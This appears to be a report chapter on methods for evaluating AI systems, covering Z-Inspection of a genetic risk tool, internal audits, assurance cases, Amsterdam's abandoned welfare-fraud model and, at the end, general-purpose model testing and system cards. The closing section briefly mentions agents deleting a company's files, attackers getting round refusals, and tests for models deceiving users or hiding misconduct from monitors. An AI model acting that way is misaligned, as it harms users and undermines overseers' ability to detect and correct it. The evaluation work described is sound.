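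Evaluators usually have to break a broad claim into smaller ones. For example, the claim that a program helps doctors explain genetic risk implies that the program's explanation is correct, that doctors understand it, and that patients understand their risk better than they would without it. A technical test can support the first of these, but the other two require studies with people. Separating the claims makes it harder to use a good technical result in place of a missing study.

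The experts split into groups by background, and each group writes its report before reading the others', so that no group sways the rest too early. They don't always agree afterwards. During work on a tool for detecting skin cancer, experts held opposing views, both with support in the scientific literature. The team discussed both views openly, and the developers reconsidered the tool's main goal.

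Next, the team looks for ethical tensions, which are conflicts between two values. Many of the experts have no training in ethics, so they use a list of common examples, such as accuracy versus fairness or privacy versus transparency.

The groups then translate their findings from their own words into the terms of the EU guidelines, a step called mapping. In an assessment of software that scored lung damage in COVID-19 patients, one finding was that doctors would struggle to see how the software had got a score from an X-ray. The team mapped this to three of the guidelines' seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, and transparency.

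Mapping gives doctors and programmers a common language, but it is subjective. In the lung assessment, more than 40 experts reported over 50 issues, and different groups assigned similar issues to very different requirements, so sorting the issues by requirement did not group the duplicates. The team used language software to find similar descriptions, then agreed on a final list by discussion. Vetter and colleagues regard the variety of mappings as a strength because it reveals different sides of a problem. This variety also makes the number of issues under a requirement a poor measure of how badly a system does on it.

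### Trade-offs and recommendations

In the resolve phase, the team advises the owners on each tension based on whether the conflict can be avoided. If it can't, the owners should say openly which value they are favouring and why. If the conflict results from a present limitation, such as too little data, the team may recommend collecting more. Sometimes a third option serves both values, and the team recommends that.

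Suppose a program might predict diabetes slightly better by reading more of a patient's DNA, but this would reduce the patient's privacy. If a test showed that a small part of the DNA predicted the disease just as well, the program's owners would not have to choose between accuracy and privacy. If the additional DNA did improve the predictions, they would have to decide whether the improvement justified collecting it.

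The owners are free to ignore the advice. The experts are also unpaid volunteers, and in past assessments they didn't have enough qualified people to review the code or test the system's security. Vetter and colleagues compare the experts' role to that of scientific peer reviewers.

### Evaluating a tool that explains genetic risk

A polygenic risk score estimates a person's inherited risk of a disease by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants. In its simplest form it is

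score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ,

where each g is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each w is a weight taken from earlier genetic studies. A doctor who sees only the total can't tell which genes made it high. Researchers at Seoul National University therefore developed XPRS, which divides the score among genes and variants and displays the result in charts. They applied it to type 2 diabetes.

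For a simple additive score, a variant's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's number of copies and the average number. If the weight is 0.05, the person has two copies and the average is 0.8, the contribution is 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06. An exact breakdown like this can explain why a score is high, but the score may still be misleading if the weights are wrong for the person's ancestry.

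*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) describes a Z-Inspection evaluation of XPRS while it was still in development. Seven people worked on ethics, law and human rights, five on healthcare and two on technology. Two members of the healthcare group had developed XPRS and are also co-authors of the evaluation. This is normal when assessors are helping to design a system, but it makes this team less independent than the one that excluded the developers of a commercial product. The list of members includes no one identified as a patient representative.

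The healthcare and technology groups raised these issues, among others:

| Issue | Why it matters | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The medical purpose is unclear | Doctors may use the same score for different decisions | Define who uses the tool, when, and for which decisions |
| The charts are hard to understand | A doctor may misinform a patient | Design separate explanations for doctors and patients |
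| The score may look more certain than it is | Doctors may rely on it too much | Show the uncertainty, and state what the score should not be used for |
| The tool may use more DNA data than it needs | Patients lose privacy for little medical benefit | Compare the accuracy of larger and smaller sets of variants |
| Accuracy may decline over time | Patients may receive outdated estimates | Alert doctors and authorities, and stop using the tool until its accuracy recovers |

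All three groups were concerned about the data, which came mainly from Korean and Japanese cohorts (groups of people studied over time). The technology group wanted a warning whenever a patient fell outside the range of the training data. The healthcare group added that even Korean patients may differ from cohort members, who tend to have regular access to healthcare. The ethics and human rights group considered how the tool could harm patients it served badly, including through misdiagnosis and false reassurance. Together, these findings suggest that the limits of the data are a reason to restrict who should receive a score.

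Some of the other issues would remain even if the predictions were perfect. A person may not want to learn about an inherited risk, and the ethics group asked how a hospital or a national screening programme would respect this right not to know. It recommended protecting people's freedom to refuse the test, but left open how to do this in mass screening. The group also asked whether insurance companies could obtain the data. Encryption would keep out hackers but not an insurer with legal access, so rules have to limit who may use the data and for what.

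The technology group rated XPRS at level 5 to 6 on a nine-level scale of technical maturity, and the evaluation concluded that the tool was not yet ready for clinical use. That conclusion seems right, mainly because nobody had yet tested whether the charts helped doctors and patients understand the risk, which is what the tool was built to do. The developers now plan a study with users.

The list of tensions is less convincing. In one entry, the evaluators claim a tension between labelling differences in accuracy between populations and having safeguards that stop doctors from using the tool on the wrong population. A hospital could easily do both, and the labels would help the safeguards work. How much DNA to use is a much better example of a trade-off.

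### What HUDERIA added

The ethics group also tried parts of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights. Z-Inspection had led to an open discussion, whereas HUDERIA gave the group a fixed set of questions about the tool's use, design and deployment, with references to specific rights and laws.

To save time, the group had ChatGPT draft the answers. Small groups reviewed the drafts, and the whole group then discussed their selections. They settled on four areas of concern: physical and mental integrity, privacy, discrimination, and children. The concern about children was probably a real addition, because children don't appear in the group's own list of ethical issues. A child's predicted risk may change with age, and learning about it early could cause needless anxiety. In the HUDERIA analysis, the group also found a high risk that other organisations would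 reuse the results, including in insurance and recruitment.

The AI-generated drafts were detailed, but the experts had to correct errors and rewrite general statements to fit the case. Reviewing the drafts was also awkward because none of the experts could explain the text or felt responsible for it. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but the experts would still have no colleague to ask why, for example, a risk was rated high. Beuthan and colleagues conclude that the drafts were useful for mapping possible risks but did not amount to an assessment.

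They also conclude that HUDERIA and Z-Inspection complement each other. This is plausible, but the team included people connected with both methods, and nobody evaluated XPRS with only one method for comparison.

### Audits, questionnaires and compliance checks

Other procedures combine evidence with less open discussion. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, propose an audit that a company's own staff carry out before release. It has five stages:

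- **Scoping.** The auditors review the purpose of the system and its possible effects on society.
- **Mapping.** They find out who is building it and how, and begin listing ways it could fail.
- **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents on the data, the model and the design, and note what is missing.
- **Testing.** They test the system, concentrating on the risks they have found.
- **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's ethical principles and decide what should change.

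The order matters because the early stages determine what the auditors test. One of the paper's two invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Beyond the obvious test of how often it recognises a smile, the scoping and mapping stages would draw attention to autistic people and people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less usual, who might not get a picture at all. The documents would then show that about 78 percent of the people in the training data were 45 or younger, which is a good reason to test the booth on older customers.

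The other example is a program that screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child dead. Raji and colleagues point out that choosing which error to reduce is a question of values, and warn auditors against treating metrics as ends in themselves. Internal auditors can see training data and early versions of a model that outsiders rarely see, and they can recommend abandoning the project. However, they judge the project against principles the company has chosen for itself.

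The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues published the capAI procedure in 2022. It is more closely tied to the law than Z-Inspection, and Vetter and colleagues consider it better suited to checking legal compliance. Both procedures cover the software and the people and institutions around it. Z-Inspection is less rigid and doesn't give teams a list of common pitfalls or required evidence. A fixed list helps inexperienced teams and makes evaluations easier to compare, but a team using one may miss a problem that isn't on it.

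*Achieving a Data-Driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI* (Felländer, Rebane and colleagues, 2022) presents DRESS-eAI, which adapts an international standard for risk management. After defining the AI system's use, the assessors send a survey of more than 150 questions to staff in different roles, including engineers, lawyers and personnel managers. The possible answers are "yes", "in progress", "not sure" and "no". The questions give equal coverage to four sources of risk, such as biased data and misuse, and four safeguards, such as accountability and transparency.

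The assessors use the answers to describe what could go wrong, rank these scenarios by likelihood and severity, and plan countermeasures. They then consult the people affected and later repeat the survey. Asking several departments is sensible because an engineer may believe there is a complaints procedure when the lawyers know there isn't one. But the answers still come from the organisation being assessed. Felländer and colleagues warn that the process could wrongly appear effective if the answers are inaccurate, so they also collect comments from staff.

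### Arguing for a conclusion

Engineers who build aircraft or oil platforms often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. A safety case is one type of assurance case, which *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) describes as a set of checkable claims, arguments and evidence intended to confirm that a system meets given requirements.

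Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, extend the idea from safety to ethics. An evaluator has to support the conclusion that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended setting, will be ethically acceptable. They define "acceptable" to mean that none of the people affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it. This doesn't require everyone to agree, since people can object for bad reasons.

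To support the conclusion, the evaluator has to show in three separate arguments that the system brings real benefits, causes no unjustified harm, and doesn't unduly restrict people's control over their own lives. For each argument, the evaluator draws up a table of who is affected and how. The evaluator then uses all three tables in a fourth argument, about justice, to examine whether the benefits, risks and restrictions are fairly distributed.

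Their example is an imaginary driverless taxi service, which may endanger pedestrians and put human taxi drivers out of work. The evaluators first look for unacceptable combinations, such as a group that bears risk and gets nothing in return. If pedestrians are in that position, the city has to change the service or compensate them, and if it can do neither, it shouldn't allow the service. The evaluators then check whether the taxis would entrench existing inequalities, for instance by leaving out disabled passengers.

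Experts and the people affected, or their representatives, then discuss whatever remains after these checks. They compare their reactions to the case with ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it. In the taxi example, they might agree to retrain the drivers and publish air quality measurements. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to be present so that the most powerful party doesn't dominate.

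An argument of this kind makes gaps in the evidence easy to find. In one written for XPRS, the claim that patients benefit would depend on the claim that the charts improve their understanding, which no study supports. Better accuracy figures wouldn't fill this gap, because they would support a different part of the argument.

A team that starts from the conclusion may collect only the evidence that favours it, so someone else should try to refute the argument. The argument's explicit structure makes this easier. It is also unclear who should be on the list of affected people. Porter and colleagues ask whether it should include miners who supply raw materials, and future generations. The longer the list, the more likely it is to include somebody who bears a risk without any benefit, and a strict evaluator might then have to reject almost every system.

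### Total scores, minimum thresholds and judgment

Evaluators can turn many findings into one decision by adding up scores, by setting minimum thresholds that the system must meet on every point, or by making a reasoned judgment. Suppose a health service is choosing between two genetic screening programs. It gives each program a mark out of 10 for each EU requirement and will accept an average of at least 7:

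| Requirement | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | 7 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9 | 7 |
| Privacy and data governance | 2 | 7 |
| Transparency | 9 | 7 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 9 | 7 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 9 | 7 |
| Accountability | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 8 | 7 |

Program A wins, although it got 2 for privacy because insurers can look up any patient's score. This failure is hard to see in the average. Similarly, in Canada's risk score, good results elsewhere can offset a grave effect on people.

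The health service could give privacy more weight. If privacy has a weight of w and the other requirements share the rest, program A's average is

9 × (1 − w) + 2 × w = 9 − 7w.

This falls below 7 only if w is more than 2/7, or about 29 percent, which is twice the weight privacy would have if every criterion counted equally. If program A had perfect marks for everything else, the weight would have to exceed 37.5 percent. The better a program does on the other criteria, the more weight privacy must have to bring the score below 7, even though the privacy failure should rule the program out whatever its other marks are.

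A minimum mark of 5 for every requirement would exclude program A. The health service would still have to check the detailed results for each requirement, because averages can hide failures there too. If a program is right for 50 percent of patients in a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, and for 90 percent of all other patients, its overall accuracy is 88 percent.

Thresholds have their own problems. A program marked 4.9 fails and one marked 5.0 passes, although no evaluator can measure transparency that precisely. Adding more checks also makes it more likely that a sound program will fail. If it has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing each of seven independent checks, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent. Someone also has to choose the thresholds. The XPRS evaluators wanted doctors to stop using the tool if its accuracy fell below a medically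 acceptable level, but they didn't say what that level was.

A reasoned judgment can consider factors that marks leave out, such as whether a failure is easy to repair. For example, Program A might become the better choice if its developer blocked the insurers' access. But two teams may judge the same facts differently, and a team under pressure can justify almost any conclusion.

The best approach is probably to combine a few strict minimums with judgment, as Porter and colleagues do when they rule out unacceptable combinations before the discussion begins. The minimums should cover failures that no benefit elsewhere could outweigh, and evaluators should set them before seeing the results. They can weigh everything else case by case, if they publish their reasons. Scores for individual requirements may still help evaluators track whether a system is improving.

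### Do these procedures improve systems?

Some organisations have reportedly made changes after an evaluation. Felländer and colleagues describe a program that sorted job seekers into three categories by how far they were from finding work. The assessors identified nine serious risk scenarios. The organisation then changed the caseworkers' screen to discourage misuse of the results, and added explanations of the program's predictions. In a second case, a plan to detect tax fraud, the organisation had an AI ethics policy a year later and intended to set up a steering committee.

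These are improvements in design and conduct, and they may well have helped, but the paper doesn't report whether caseworkers made better decisions or whether fewer job seekers ended up in the wrong category. It also has no comparison group, so the organisations might have made some of the changes anyway. All five authors list an affiliation with anch.AI, the company behind the method.

Most of the evidence for Z-Inspection also comes from people involved in it. In *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare*, Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025) write on behalf of the Z-Inspection initiative that such assessments have led to better systems and greater trust, but they acknowledge that there is still little evidence about long-term performance or public trust in real clinical use. Vetter and colleagues kept only those changes to the process that had proved useful in at least one further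 assessment, but they judged usefulness from their own experience and from interviews. Z-Inspection teams also assessed the cardiac arrest software used in Copenhagen. The randomised trial there measured the effect of the software's alerts, so it does not show whether the assessment helped.

Outside opinions of Z-Inspection are scarcer, and not all are impartial. Zhou and Chen, who propose their own method, criticise Z-Inspection for asking general questions and paying little attention to the needs of particular fields and users. The XPRS evaluation is a good counterexample to the point about fields, since its healthcare group dealt with problems specific to genetic risk scores. The criticism about users is stronger, because the evaluators had no feedback from doctors or patients who had tried the charts.

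There is even less evidence for the other two procedures. Raji and colleagues illustrate their audit with imaginary clients, and Porter and colleagues use an imaginary taxi service. Raji and colleagues also point to aviation, which has a long tradition of audits and checklists and about one accident per two million commercial flights. This is some reason for optimism, but aviation also has strict regulators and decades of accident reports, so it is hard to say how much of its safety is due to the audits.

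In a better test, a large company or government could choose at random which of its AI projects receive a full evaluation and which receive the usual review. A year later, outsiders who didn't know which projects were in which group could count the serious problems in each. A cheaper study would have two teams evaluate the same system separately and compare their findings. If one team found the insurers' access to genetic data and the other missed it, the health service would learn how much its decision depended on which team it had asked.

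## What happened when a city tried to do everything right?

Amsterdam used most of the methods described so far on Smart Check, its program for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested it for bias, assessed its risks, consulted benefit recipients and ran a pilot, then abandoned it in November 2023. It also let journalists examine the program, so the case is unusually well documented. The people involved still disagree about what went wrong.

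### What the city wanted

Dutch officials had reasons to be careful. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the national scandal over childcare benefits. The authorities used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

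The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. More than half of its investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. One internal document projected that the program would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

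### How it built the program

The 15 features, or pieces of data about each applicant, included assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. They knew that the remaining features might still correlate with such traits.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. A caseworker can see, for example, how much an applicant's assets raised the score. This is an advantage over a model that nobody can interpret, but it doesn't show whether assets ought to count. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studied an uninterpretable fraud model that a large Dutch city used to run. It identified five types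 of hazard and concluded that several major ones would have remained even with an interpretable model.

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a university laboratory that the city consulted, told the journalists that such data carry old biases into the new model.

Amsterdam also consulted its data protection officer, a city commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved the project. But the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, heard the plan in late 2021 and in March 2022 called for the project to end. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city would process a great deal of personal data to find a few irregularities, and that nobody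 had democratic control over such algorithms. The council estimated that about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

The city responded by removing age and some other variables. This dealt with part of the first objection, but changing the variables could not address the complaint about democratic control. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. He may be right, but the members had also given reasons that didn't depend on how well the program worked.

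### One model, several answers about bias

Lighthouse Reports calculated several fairness measures for the first version of the model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |

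By three of these measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, but the third row points the other way. A flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The first three rows are connected, because multiplying the first by the third gives the second:

- Non-Dutch: 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%
- Dutch: 34.58% × 39.60% ≈ 13.7%

The model's flags were correct more often for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, but it flagged non-Dutch applicants at such a high rate that a larger share of them faced a needless investigation.

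The city chose to equalise the second measure, the false positive share, because it reasoned that needless investigations harm people and the groups should bear that burden equally. It rejected the third measure, the false discovery rate, as too narrowly concerned with the efficiency of the predictions. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the fourth measure, the false positive rate. A city can calculate the share by investigating only the applications that the model flags, but to calculate the rate it would also have to find out how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

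The false positive share has a drawback because it divides the mistakes by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. The figures in the table imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47 percent of the Dutch ones were "investigation-worthy". Caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries, so this sample probably contained a much higher share of suspect cases than an ordinary batch of applications. If the city had succeeded completely and the model had wrongly flagged 14 percent of each group, it would have flagged 14/40, or 35 percent, of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 14/53, or 26 percent, of the Dutch ones. An innocent non-Dutch applicant could reasonably call that unequal, even though the model would have passed the city's test.

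### Correcting the first model

In 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff then investigated the flagged cases again to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

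The city sensibly tested its caseworkers too, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias to the model's, with more wrongful investigations of women and Dutch nationals. Overall, though, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. This means making some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. Suppose the data contain 100 applicants with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled that way. The reweighting could go like this:

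| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Both groups now appear equally suspect, so the model gains less from features that correlate with nationality. These numbers are invented, but the city adjusted the weights of the same four categories in the same directions. Reweighting makes the data more accurate if the original difference came from prejudiced caseworkers, but less accurate if one group really did make mistakes on the form more often. It's impossible to tell which is the case from the labels alone.

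In testing, the method made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities, and the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The Municipality of Amsterdam wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim is still in the entry, which now lists the program as "out of use".

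The correction worsened other disparities that the city didn't look for. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as one would expect when the groups' base rates differ. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting widened that difference. The city said later that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

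Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had written to warn officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The pilot

The city used the reweighted model on real applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July, according to the city's own register. A flag could now lead to a real investigation. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The first model had the opposite bias in both cases. The main aim had been to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose, and the chance that an investigation would find something hardly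 changed.

The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable, stating that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right about performance. Lighthouse Reports has published its code and the totals it received, so its version is easier to check. De Koning told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, which fits the description of the bias analysis as inconclusive.

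It is also unclear what the model was compared with. The Pulitzer Center says a human and the program both reviewed each application. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model did no better than caseworkers is based on comparing one summer's applicants with those of earlier years.

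De Koning and others wanted perhaps 12 more months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead, and the city council agreed the following April.

### What probably went wrong, and what nobody knows

The extra investigations probably occurred because suspect cases were much rarer among ordinary applicants than in the training data. Suppose a model flags 60 percent of the cases worth investigating and 30 percent of the others. If half of 100 applications are worth investigating, it flags 45, 30 of them correctly. If only 7 are, it flags about 32, only 4 of them correctly. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for the pilot and that the city could easily have raised it.

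Nobody has explained the new biases, and it isn't clear that a higher cut-off would have removed them. The reweighting may have gone too far, which could account for the reversal by nationality. But the city hadn't reweighted by gender, so the reversal between men and women would need another cause. The applicants of 2023 may also have differed from earlier ones. The staff who judged whether each flag was right may have shaped the results too, since the pilot's errors fell on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' own errors had done, but this could equally be a coincidence.

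Chance could also explain at least the difference between men and women. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, a rate 22 percent higher for women would be 12.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points, which includes zero. If the model had wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men and 24.4 percent of the women, the interval would just exclude zero. A relative figure such as "22 percent more likely" is therefore not enough to judge how strong the evidence is. The city might have learned more from the extra 12 months, but applicants in those months would have borne the risk of an unfair model.

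### How outsiders tested the program

The journalists had the model and its code but not the applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the journalists know of.

The totals were tables of right and wrong flags for eight characteristics: gender, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. They covered three sets of data (training and test, pre-pilot, and pilot) and the model before and after reweighting. The journalists could use them to calculate any of the usual fairness measures, including ones the city hadn't chosen, which is how they found the bias against parents. But separate tables for gender and citizenship can't show how the model treated migrant women, so this part of de Zwart's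 warning remained untested.

Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have sent wrong or invented numbers. It saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched unpublished internal reports. It was more concerned that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. Staff couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and the new figures for the reweighted model differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed much the same, but if a careful city can't repeat its own test two years later, an outsider who finds a discrepancy will struggle to tell an honest mistake from deception.

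Remote testing could still be useful elsewhere, since public systems in use are rarely evaluated independently. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, notes that there is little evidence about how such systems behave inside the organisations that use them.

### Rotterdam, where nobody ran the test

Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its welfare recipients by suspected fraud, and each year investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Its 315 features, compared with 15 in Amsterdam's model, included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance. Lighthouse Reports found that the model gave higher scores to parents, women, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch, among others.

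The model wasn't a good predictor either. The city's own evaluation found it only 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. If random checks found violations in 10 of 100 cases, the model would find them in 15.

Rotterdam's code included a script to test whether the model put too many people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status in the high-risk group. The city confirmed that it had not used the script. It also said it suspended the model after similar internal assessments found a bias it couldn't remove, so it may have been partly aware of the problem. But the model had been in use from 2017 to 2021, whereas Amsterdam found bias before Smart Check affected any real applicant, and again within months of the pilot.

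The difference also limited what outsiders could learn. The journalists could make two copies of Rotterdam's training data, label everyone a man in one and a woman in the other, and compare the scores. But they had no data on how often the model was wrong about each group, so they couldn't produce a table of errors like Amsterdam's. That is partly why Amsterdam's failure, which the city measured, looks worse.

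### Three lessons people have drawn

On a favourable reading, the evaluation worked, because the city set out what the program had to achieve, tried it on a limited number of people and stopped when it failed. De Koning praised this willingness to "see if it was going to work". The city spent about €500,000, by its own rough estimate, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff who could talk to people in person.

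Stopping the program left bias in the welfare process, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose errors, by its own analysis, fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". The ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by the time the journalists published. The failure to address human bias is the weakest part of Amsterdam's record, because the city had already gathered some of the evidence.

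The reversal of the bias is still unexplained, so nobody can say which change would have prevented it. This makes it harder to argue that the method was sound but poorly executed. People who hold that view can point to the cut-off, the missing comparison with caseworkers and the overlooked parents, all of which seem fixable. Chen expects any solution to need trial and error. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, thought starting with one of the most complicated systems might have been unfortunate, though he also said the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

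De Zwart accepted that the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, but still considered the project "fundamentally a bad idea" because it used data on past behaviour to judge what people would do in future. Amnesty International (2023) argued that it is practically impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination. In June 2026, it called for a ban on risk profiling by governments and for public bodies to stop using such systems immediately, according to van Trigt (2026) in a Dutch magazine on public administration. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that evaluates government systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

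Unavoidable bias is not enough on its own to reject the algorithm, since it would rule out caseworkers too. The objection to the purpose is stronger. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether using COMPAS to decide whom to detain before trial would be just if its racial disparity disappeared. He argues that fairness is a property of the whole institution and that statistics about the algorithm have little bearing on it. Applied to Amsterdam, this means that equal error rates in the pilot would have satisfied de Koning, but the Participation Council would still have objected to processing everyone's data to find the 3 percent.

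The council's members would then have to explain how the city should choose whom to check. Random checks would treat everyone alike, but at that rate of fraud, about 97 in 100 would find none. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, which also treated everyone alike but was very intrusive. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, and other advocates wanted the city to address problems they considered more pressing, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living and the requirement that recipients document every change in their circumstances.

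De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to look for people who are entitled to assistance but haven't applied. If it made a mistake, someone would get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator. The city would still have to search the data of people who had never asked it for anything, so it would need to answer the privacy objection here too.

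## How are general-purpose models evaluated when their use is not fixed?

Amsterdam knew what Smart Check was for, who would operate it and which 15 facts it would receive, but the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, knows none of this in advance. The same model may help a tenant complain to a landlord and delete a company's files after someone connects it to the company's computers. Developers can test only a sample of possible uses before release, so evaluators have to judge how far the results apply to other uses.

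### Turning open-ended use into tests

The city could test Smart Check by comparing its flags with past investigations. A chatbot has no comparable set of cases, because people can ask it anything and many requests have several good answers. Its users also vary, so information about drug doses that helps a nurse could endanger a suicidal teenager.

General-purpose models are harder to evaluate when they act as agents, using tools to carry out a series of actions, because their mistakes can accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 60 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Johnson argues that tests of a model by itself no longer work once it has memory, tools and continuing work, because early actions affect what happens later. Evaluators would then have to examine whole sequences of actions.

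Evaluators can make the task manageable by starting from particular uses. Choong and colleagues asked experts in financial services to describe uses of AI on a worksheet, including who would use the system, who else it would affect, and what good and harm it might do. The researchers then used a language model to turn six broad uses, such as call centre support and reporting suspicious transactions, into 107 detailed scenarios, which people reviewed at three stages. Publishing the scenarios lets readers see what an evaluation covers, but the approach needs many scenarios even for six uses in one industry.

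Evaluators can also start from general values and look for tests of each. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (Ivanov and Penchev, 2024) describes COMPL-AI, a framework that assigns about 27 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) to the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI. Its developers ran them on 12 language models, all now out of date. They had no technical test for human agency and oversight, understandably, because whether anyone can oversee a system depends largely on the workplace. Under transparency, they included an exam covering 57 subjects to measure what a model can do, but a higher-scoring model isn't necessarily any clearer about its limits.

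### What a system card contains

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its main parts cover the following:

| Part | What OpenAI tested |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Whether the model could carry out serious cyberattacks, among other things |
| Harmful requests | How it responds to difficult conversations, including ones about self-harm and violence |
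| Robustness | Whether attackers can get round its refusals or take control of it |
| Health and factual accuracy | Whether its answers are sound |
| Alignment | Whether it respects restrictions and avoids deceiving users |
| Monitorability | Whether people can detect misconduct from its actions and written reasoning |

Most of this evaluation belongs to the capability layer of Weidinger and colleagues' framework. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, also ran alignment tests.

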